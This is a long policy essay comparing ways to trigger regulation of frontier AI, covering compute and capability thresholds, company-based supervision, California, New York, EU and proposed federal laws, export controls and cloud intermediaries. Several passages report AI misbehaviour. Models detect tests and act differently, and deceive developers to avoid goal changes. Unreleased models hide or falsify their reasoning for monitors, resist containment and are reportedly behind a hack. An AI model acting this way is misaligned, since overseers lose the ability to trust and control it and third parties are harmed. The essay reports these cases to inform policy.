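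Companies increasingly combine several models, for example by having one plan a task, others write the code and another check it. If ten models each took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, the total would be three times the EU's threshold, but no single model would reach it. Nobody knows in general whether such a group is as capable as one large model, so adding up their training operations would not be a reliable solution. A strict threshold might also encourage companies to use several smaller models to stay below it. Toner and Fist compare this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to divide large payments into smaller ones.

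The number of models above each threshold is growing quickly. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above 10^25 by June 2025, and the number must now be much higher. Far fewer had passed 10^26 by then, though Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released that February, used several times that much compute. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They also considered a moving threshold that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, but developers could not know in advance exactly where the threshold would be.

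These problems make a compute threshold a bad test of whether a model is dangerous, but it can still help a regulator decide which models to examine first. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold that legislators set today. Covering too many models wastes money, but a regulator can limit the waste by exempting models that prove harmless. Missing a small but dangerous model is a worse error, and adjusting the threshold won't fix it.

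### Testing for dangerous abilities

A legislator could instead apply a rule to any model that can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The rule would cover a small model with that ability and exempt a large one without it. It would also stay relevant if developers changed their training methods.

A test result depends on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model solves a hacking problem in 2% of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably conclude that it lacks the ability. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 87%, and an attacker who can tell when an attack has worked needs only one. The regulator must therefore specify how many attempts, how much time and which software tools the model gets, but a determined attacker may use more of each. Models can also detect some tests and behave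 differently in them.

Some dangerous properties are hard even to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention experiments in which models deceived their developers to avoid having their goals changed, and note that researchers disagree about what the results imply for ordinary use. A rule triggered by "a propensity to deceive" would need an agreed test, which doesn't exist. Such properties may also emerge partway through training, when they are especially hard to measure.

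A capability trigger can discourage developers from testing their models. If expensive duties begin only when someone finds a dangerous ability, the developer that searches most carefully is the most likely to face them, while a careless competitor can honestly report that it found nothing. The obvious remedy is to base the testing requirement on a different trigger, and training computation is a reasonable choice because it does not depend on what the tests find. Toner and Fist discuss combinations of this kind, including a broad rule from which developers could exempt themselves by showing responsible behaviour. They also suggest the number of users as an additional trigger, which would help with models that are dangerous mainly because so many people rely on them.

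### California's vetoed bill

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A later amendment added the condition that the computation cost more than $100 million, so that the bill would not cover ordinary models as chips became cheaper. Developers would have had to write safety plans explaining how they would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain events that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sued for damages if their failure to do so led to one.

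Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

Newsom made a good point about small models. That same month, OpenAI had released o1-mini alongside an early version of o1. It outperformed many frontier models at coding, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. This was a reason to add another trigger, though, and a law that misses some dangerous models can still be better than no law. A law written to meet his objection about high-risk settings would have left out a model that escaped its developer's control before anyone used it. California's later Senate Bill 53 kept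 the figure of 10^26 and combines it with a test of the developer's revenue.

### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act puts some duties on the developers of all general-purpose models, such as documenting the model for companies that build on it and publishing a summary of the training data. It adds more for models with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models and others with a comparable impact. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. For a developer of such a model, the law works as follows:

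1. The developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides.
3. It tests the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and then assesses and reduces the risks it finds.
4. It protects the model against theft and reports serious incidents.

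The Commission can also place a smaller model in the category because of its abilities or its number of users, so the EU already combines a compute threshold with other triggers. In July 2025, independent experts gave the Commission a code of practice that explains how developers can meet the duties. Most of the leading Western developers signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies.

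These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order developers to reduce risks, and restrict models or remove them from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

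A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Act requires the developer to meet its obligations and keep evidence that it has, and lets the Commission intervene if the developer does this poorly. This reduces delay, but officials may discover a problem only after millions of people have access to the model. The Act also generally does not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as the company does not need the model to provide a product or service and nobody's rights are affected. A secret research model that misbehaved inside the company could therefore fall outside the Act.

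### American restrictions in 2026

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, created a capability trigger. It told officials to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

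A secret test is harder for a developer to train for, but the developer cannot tell how close a planned model is to the threshold for the rules unless officials share their results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary system could miss dangerous models if major developers refused to take part, the definition was too narrow, or the review was too short.

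Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a compulsory power. The Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related model with advanced hacking abilities. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone.

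The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique it had seen amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official thought Anthropic had caused the restrictions by responding poorly to the concerns. The Commerce Department had not published its letter or its evidence, so outsiders could not judge which account was more accurate.

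Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions as the legal basis for the letter. A 2018 law allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

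Both were an awkward fit. A customer who uses a model through an API receives its answers but not the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export as long as the supplier did not transfer the underlying code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the power did not yet exist. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also calls the export rules a strained fit. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' abilities gave the government a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

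On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. By 1 July it had decided to lift the controls, as Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and officials approved access one customer at a time, according to an internal memo described in NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI complied but said this should not become the normal procedure. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now deciding which companies could have the newest models. A White House official denied that the government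 approves releases.

The administration finalised its voluntary framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to give key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The public does not know which models the framework covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). It is also unclear whether developers may share them with other governments. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers until it was sure that American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

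The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". That seems largely right, because a company would find it hard to refuse a request from a government that had just shut down its competitor's best model. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further, describing the June directive as the mandatory approval system that the executive order had disclaimed. But the order disclaimed only compulsory licensing authorised by its own section on model releases. It does not stop an agency from using another law, as the Commerce Department did.

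The model triggered these restrictions only in that officials named particular models. A competitor reading about the June directive could not have worked out whether its next model would need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the department may have had little choice but to issue one-off private orders, because the government was unwilling to consider broader safety rules. If so, the lack of a published rule led to a harsher restriction than a rule might have imposed.

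### Whether approval slows useful technology

Requiring approval before release can delay benefits in every industry that builds on a model. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the American restrictions could slow innovation and help Chinese developers win customers abroad. OpenAI argued that withholding strong models leaves hospitals, utilities and software companies without tools to defend themselves. Anthropic thinks no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were grounds for withdrawing it, since nobody knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

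The effect of a review on a developer depends heavily on how long it delays release. If a developer finishes a better model every four months, a 30-day review that began only when each model was finished would make each one a month late, but the developer could still release three a year. The delay would be shorter if the review overlapped with the developer's own testing. A 90-day review would take up three-quarters of the time before the next model was ready and remove much of the benefit of being first.

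Uncertainty can do more damage than a fixed delay. Application builders can plan around a model that will arrive in 30 days, just as computer makers planned around Intel's next chip, but they can't plan around the sudden loss of a model they already use. Anthropic received the June directive at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and had to cut off its customers abruptly.

A short delay may also make the eventual release safer. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which implies that attackers will soon have similar tools without safeguards. If hospitals and software companies get a new model first, they can use part of that time to find and repair their own vulnerabilities. Early access answers OpenAI's concern about defenders only if enough of them receive it, and a government choosing customers one by one will probably leave out most small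 ones. The argument doesn't support a delay much longer than six to seven months, because by then attackers could use an open-weight model instead.

Approval is therefore easiest to justify for a few models with a specific, measured danger, and for a limited time. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would need a published trigger, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. If courts treated a model's software or output as protected speech, the US Constitution might require much the same safeguards. A company could then challenge officials' tests in court, whereas OpenAI could not easily challenge a request it had agreed to follow.

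## Rules triggered by the company

An entity-based rule can govern everything a large developer does, including how it protects its research and what it does with models it never releases. Its main weakness is that it misses small companies, which can also build dangerous models. California and New York therefore combine a test of the model with a test of the company's size, and Congress has considered doing the same.

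### Supervising a developer like a bank

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They define this research to include work on models trained on extensive and varied data and intended to have a wide range of intellectual abilities comparable to or better than a typical person's. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on computing power.

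The obligations could be as light as disclosing facts about a company's riskiest activities, such as training, safety tests and important internal uses of its models. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent auditors for especially risky decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with continuous inspections and security clearances for staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between these options, and say they might disagree with each other if they tried.

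Ball and Ramakrishnan's main precedent is banking. American law often regulates banks according to characteristics such as their size, but regulates medicines drug by drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this makes sense because banks and drug makers create risk at different times. A bank provides its services continuously, so a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does later.

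A model that customers reach through an API is more like the bank's product, because the developer keeps changing it and attackers keep looking for ways around its safeguards. An open-weight model is closer to the pill, because the developer no longer controls the copies. The two industries also differ less than they seem to, because the FDA inspects drug factories as well as approving drugs. Rules triggered by a product can therefore include duties on how the company works.

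Banking also shows how a size threshold can go wrong. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face stricter federal standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and collapsed the following March. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, but also found that the lighter approach to banks of that size had weakened supervision, and that supervisors were too slow to make the bank fix the problems they did find.

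### Risks that do not come from one model

Suppose a developer discovers a much better way to train models but guards the secret badly, and a foreign government steals it and builds a powerful model. The theft would make the world more dangerous even if the developer had followed every rule about its own models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a company that fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, and one that quietly abolishes an internal body meant to prevent such failures.

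Two models can also be riskier together than apart. One might be a very capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and the other a weak model trained on dangerous data. Each might pass its own safety test, but the agent could gain dangerous abilities if someone inside the company let it consult the weaker model.

Automated research causes a different problem for model-based rules. A developer could use a model above the compute threshold to invent a more efficient design, then train an equally powerful successor below the threshold. Lawyers could argue about whether the successor has the same legal status as the first model. If the law covers the company, they don't need to settle this.

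Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how large a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its models. Between those reports, the company would also have to report any decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or create a serious risk. Regulators would still have to interpret "major" and "substantially", but a company could not avoid reporting by releasing a new model under an old name.

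### Testing a spending threshold

A small company with efficient methods is the hardest case for this trigger. DeepSeek spent $294,000 on turning V3 into R1, a tiny fraction of the $1 billion threshold. The trigger would count all of a company's spending on research into such models, though, including failed experiments, salaries and earlier models, so a company with cheap training runs could still reach it. But a firm that copied published methods and started from someone else's open-weight model could stay far below it.

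Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier. They suggest a second entity-based regime if the number of such companies is manageable, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if there are too many. They also consider strict limits on possessing powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt the limits would work without international cooperation. They admit they have no very good answer. They reply that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks and need supervision, which is true but doesn't address the risks from the companies behind them.

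A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending. If it spent $1.8 billion through three affiliates, each could report $600 million. Banking regulators, for example, already look at whether companies are under common control, and a statute could add up the spending of all such companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that evasion would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. Partnerships would be harder. If an independent cloud company supplied computing power in return for shares in the developer, lawmakers would have to decide whether the value of that computing power counts as the developer's spending.

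The trigger could also cover companies that create little risk, such as a large firm that trained many modest language models. A carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software would fall outside the sample definition, because its models do not aim at a wide range of intellectual tasks. To apply the definition of covered research, an official therefore has to look at what a company's models are for before adding up its costs, which brings back part of the problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. Supervising a harmless company wastes money, but the waste is limited when only a handful of companies qualify.

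Company-based rules are hard to enforce against foreign developers. A legislature can easily write a law that covers a foreign company, but regulators need access to the company's accounts to check its research budget. American state commissions had the same difficulty in the 1920s with holding companies in other states. A government can threaten to exclude a foreign developer from its market, but that threat matters little to a developer that publishes its models for free download. Use-based rules can still cover domestic firms that build on such a model.

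An entity-based rule can govern a domestic developer's decision to publish an open-weight model. For instance, it could require the company to test how easily someone could remove the safeguards and to have its board approve the release. After the release, the company has little left to supervise, and anyone who modifies the model is probably too small to trigger the rule.

### Entrenchment and capture

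A high threshold protects small firms from compliance costs. If supervision cost a company $20 million a year, that would be 2% of a $1 billion research budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would exempt the second company, so it is less likely to entrench large developers than a law that covers every developer. A company approaching the threshold would have some reason to stay below it, but $20 million is unlikely to deter a firm that expects to earn billions from a better model.

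Capture is a more serious worry. A regulator supervising five or ten companies would depend on them for information and probably hire from them, and its staff might hope to work for them later. The companies would also know which agency to lobby. Jarrell thought electricity companies had captured their regulators.

Developers are already trying to influence the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic had publicly supported a power to block unsafe releases. This lobbying is a good reason to publish regulators' findings and give outsiders a way to challenge their decisions,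 although it does not prove capture and lawmakers need technical advice from somebody.

Use-based rules are less exposed to this danger because they spread supervision across many agencies and thousands of companies. But this also means no agency follows what the largest developers are doing as a whole.

### Models without customers

If a developer uses a model only to write code and run experiments inside the company, there is no outside deployer to regulate and no customer to notice or report strange behaviour.

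Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. In internal tests, the models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

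The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check what happened in the tests. But outsiders can see some of what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a website that distributes AI models, so a model can harm other companies even if it has no customers.

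OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

A law that applied only to released models could make the problem worse, because a developer expecting a long review or a refusal might keep its best model for its own research. The public would then lose access to the model and still bear some of the risk.

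An entity-based law could require the company to tell a regulator about its most capable internal models, restrict which computer systems those models can reach, and keep records of what they do. Two bills before Congress deal with parts of this. According to Rep. Lieu's office, the AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to shut down a system that escapes human control and to preserve evidence after a failure. According to a summary from Rep. Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how well AI systems can develop other AI systems. The bill responds to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research.

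A rule that requires tests before "internal deployment" must define when deployment begins. Engineers run a model throughout its training, and a company could describe months of useful work as testing. Requiring regular reports on every powerful model would reduce this problem, because the company would have to file them whether it called the work testing or deployment. The reports would also give the regulator a collection of secrets that foreign spies would want to steal.

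### California's and New York's mixed triggers

California's Senate Bill 53, the successor to the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to match California's law more closely.

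| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Model test | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Test for a large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

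In California, every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish certain employees for reporting serious dangers. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one where the model gives expert help with biological weapons or escapes its developer's control.

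Some of these duties apply to models that nobody outside the company uses. A large developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also report any model that deceives the company to get round its controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An internal model that behaved as Axios's sources describe could trigger this reporting duty.

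Four hypothetical developers show how California's trigger differs from Ball and Ramakrishnan's:

| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly frontier research | SB 53 | $1 billion research trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | 3 × 10^26 | $5 billion | $4 billion | All duties | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | $1.5 billion | Basic duties | Covered |
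| Large firm with modest models | 5 × 10^25 | $50 billion | $2 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Small, efficient firm | 5 × 10^25 | $100 million | $200 million | Not covered | Not covered |

A trigger based on revenue is slow to identify a start-up that does research before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product on the market. A trigger based on research spending would identify such a company sooner. Neither trigger covers a small, efficient firm, even if its model is dangerous. Covering that firm requires a regulator that can also designate models based on their abilities, as the European Commission can.

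The penalties are small. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million. Bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably matter more to such a company than the fine.

In an early dispute in California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its own framework promised for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework called for those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. A law that makes companies keep their own promises lets them adapt their methods quickly, but it also gives them a reason to make few promises and keep them vague.

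There is little public evidence yet on whether the law prevents accidents. California's first anonymised summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi expects the way California carries out its law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

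### The federal proposals

Congress had passed none of the main frontier AI bills by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious contenders: a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Earlier in the year, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte had released a draft called the Great American AI Act and then the original FRONTIER Act. Senate negotiators had also drafted a bill based on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others.

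All of these proposals place their main duties on AI developers. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the Great American AI Act would not directly cover most deployers. The proposals differ more in what triggers their rules and what they would allow the government to do.

| Proposal | What triggers the main duties | Main duty or federal power | Effect on state law |
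|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | A frontier model and the developer's revenue | Published safety frameworks | Overrides rules on development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | More than 10^26 operations, with duties that vary by company size | Independent audits and a power to suspend development or deployment | Overrides new rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures |
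| Senate draft, September | Being an AI firm | Duty of care and a power to block models | Overrides state AI laws |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Developing advanced AI | Outside evaluation and a power to block models, but no binding safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act, December | Releasing an advanced model | Approval before release | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Using a frontier model, inside or outside the company | Government tests, binding standards and a power to block models | Leaves stronger laws in place |

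The Great American AI Act draft resembled the state laws but added a revenue test for ordinary frontier developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the threshold was $50 million, so the start-up with $20 million in the earlier example would have had no duties as a frontier developer. Large developers were those with more than $500 million in revenue. Unlike California's law, the draft might have required developers to report the theft of a model before anyone was hurt, because its definition of a serious safety incident did not require actual harm. But the definition left out models that deceive their developers to evade control, which matters most for internal models.

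The July FRONTIER Act also had a mixed trigger. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. How much a developer had to do then depended on its size. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, told Ripon Advance that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

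The MONITOR Act is closer to a licensing system for models. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Published rules would be better than private letters and requests, but a system built around model releases gives the regulator less reason to watch a model that the company keeps internal.

The SAFE AI Act draft deals with internal models most directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external use. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much it invests in developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against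 third parties, so the victim of a hack by an internal model could sue the developer.

These duties, like those Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind, cover the company's conduct as a whole, but the draft gives the government much more power than a disclosure law would. A cap on capability growth would also depend on capability tests and share their weaknesses. Human oversight of research may be easier to check. For example, a rule could require a named employee to approve each large training run.

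Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but at first would have to do so without the evaluators in place. The outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) limits these orders to models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and adds civil penalties for violations.

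The proposals also differ on who should do the testing. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations, which may attract experts more easily than a government agency can. But if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, a strict one may lose business. Government evaluators avoid that conflict, and they have a precedent in the federal examiners who work full time at the largest American banks. However, the government would have to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

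### Federal rules on development and state rules on use

The draft Great American AI Act would have pre-empted (overridden) state laws mainly at one level of the supply chain, the development of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws at this level for three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the Act would have spared rules that apply after deployment and laws of general applicability, such as a ban on fraud. States could have kept their laws on companion chatbots, but the Act might have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

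Dividing authority this way has a sensible argument behind it. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it in every state, so conflicting state rules on training could be very costly, but a state can regulate its own employers and hospitals without affecting those in other states. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes supporters' view that a single national standard would help innovation and reduce fragmentation.

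State frontier laws conflict only slightly so far. A developer can write one safety framework for California and New York and meet both incident deadlines by reporting to each state on the faster schedule. The case for overriding state laws would be stronger if states began to require different tests or training methods.

Critics usually object that Congress would remove more protection than it added. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework proposed until then, but thought its pre-emption made it harmful overall. The danger is greatest for internal models, because the surviving state laws on AI use would not cover them. If the federal rules were weak, nobody would have effective authority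 over these models.

The boundary between development and use would also cause disputes. If a state bans discriminatory hiring tools and a vendor can comply only by getting the developer to retrain its model, the state's rule on use affects development. A court could extend the Fourth Circuit's reasoning about telephones, which people used for both local and interstate calls, and strike down state rules on AI use unless Congress clearly protected them.

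The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, it would have displaced new state laws on third-party audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving deployment and use to the states. Stan reported in September that the Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws. By December the politics had changed, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

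### An industry regulator modelled on FINRA

Another option is for the industry to supervise itself under government oversight, as American stockbrokers do. Brokerage firms generally have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, before they can deal with the public. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and punishes violators. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

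An AI equivalent could require every developer above a spending or revenue threshold to join. Membership would have to be compulsory because the most careless developer would gain the most by staying out. Voluntary reliability standards for the electricity grid failed to prevent the 2003 blackout. The organization could also pay higher salaries than a government agency and revise technical standards faster than Congress can amend a law.

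Critics of self-regulation object that the regulated companies have too much influence over the regulator. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that FINRA staff, despite warnings from several sources, had missed chances to investigate the financier Allen Stanford before the government exposed his $7 billion fraud. The problem would be worse for an AI body, because FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and no single one dominates it, while a body with five to ten members would depend on each of them for a large share of its budget. Its members could also agree on standards that suited them and excluded competitors, as the makers of steel conduit tried to do with the National Electrical Code.

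Ball has proposed a related system in which developers could choose among government-authorised private regulators and would gain protection from many lawsuits by joining one. These regulators might compete by being lenient, and protection from lawsuits would remove one of the pressures on developers to be careful. Ball and Ramakrishnan differ on how far regulation should replace ordinary liability.

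Courts also limit what a private regulator can do alone. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision. An AI industry body would probably face a similar limit if it tried to shut down a developer, so a government agency would still need the power to act in an emergency.

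## Rules on cloud providers, distributors and firms that modify models

Companies that provide AI models can control access only while the models run on their computers. A cloud company can cut off a customer, and a developer can refuse a request that arrives through its API, but neither can control a model that someone has downloaded and runs elsewhere. Once a foreign developer has published a model, a government can regulate mainly the domestic firms that host it, modify it or build it into products. Rules on those firms would do little to stop a competent criminal who runs the model on his own computers.

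### What intermediaries can observe and refuse

The nearest equivalents of electric wires in AI are cloud companies, APIs and model hubs, which are websites that distribute open-weight models.

| Intermediary | Can observe | Can refuse | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company renting out machines | Accounts, payments and the amount of computing | A customer | Easily tell what a customer is computing |
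| Company running a model's API | Requests and answers | A request, a customer or a fine-tuning job | Be sure who is behind an account |
| Model hub | Uploaded files, their descriptions and the number of downloads | A file | Recall copies or see how people use them |

One company can be in two of these rows. Amazon rents out machines on which customers can run whatever they like, and also offers a catalogue of models through its Bedrock service. Amazon knows which model a Bedrock customer is using, but usually not what is on a rented machine. A law on "cloud companies" therefore has to specify which service it means.

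Cloud companies are well placed to notice frontier training. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Removing a model's safeguards is far cheaper. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, puts the cost for one powerful open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing. At the same hourly price, $3,000 would rent 64 chips for about a day, an order that would not stand out among those of a large cloud company's other customers.

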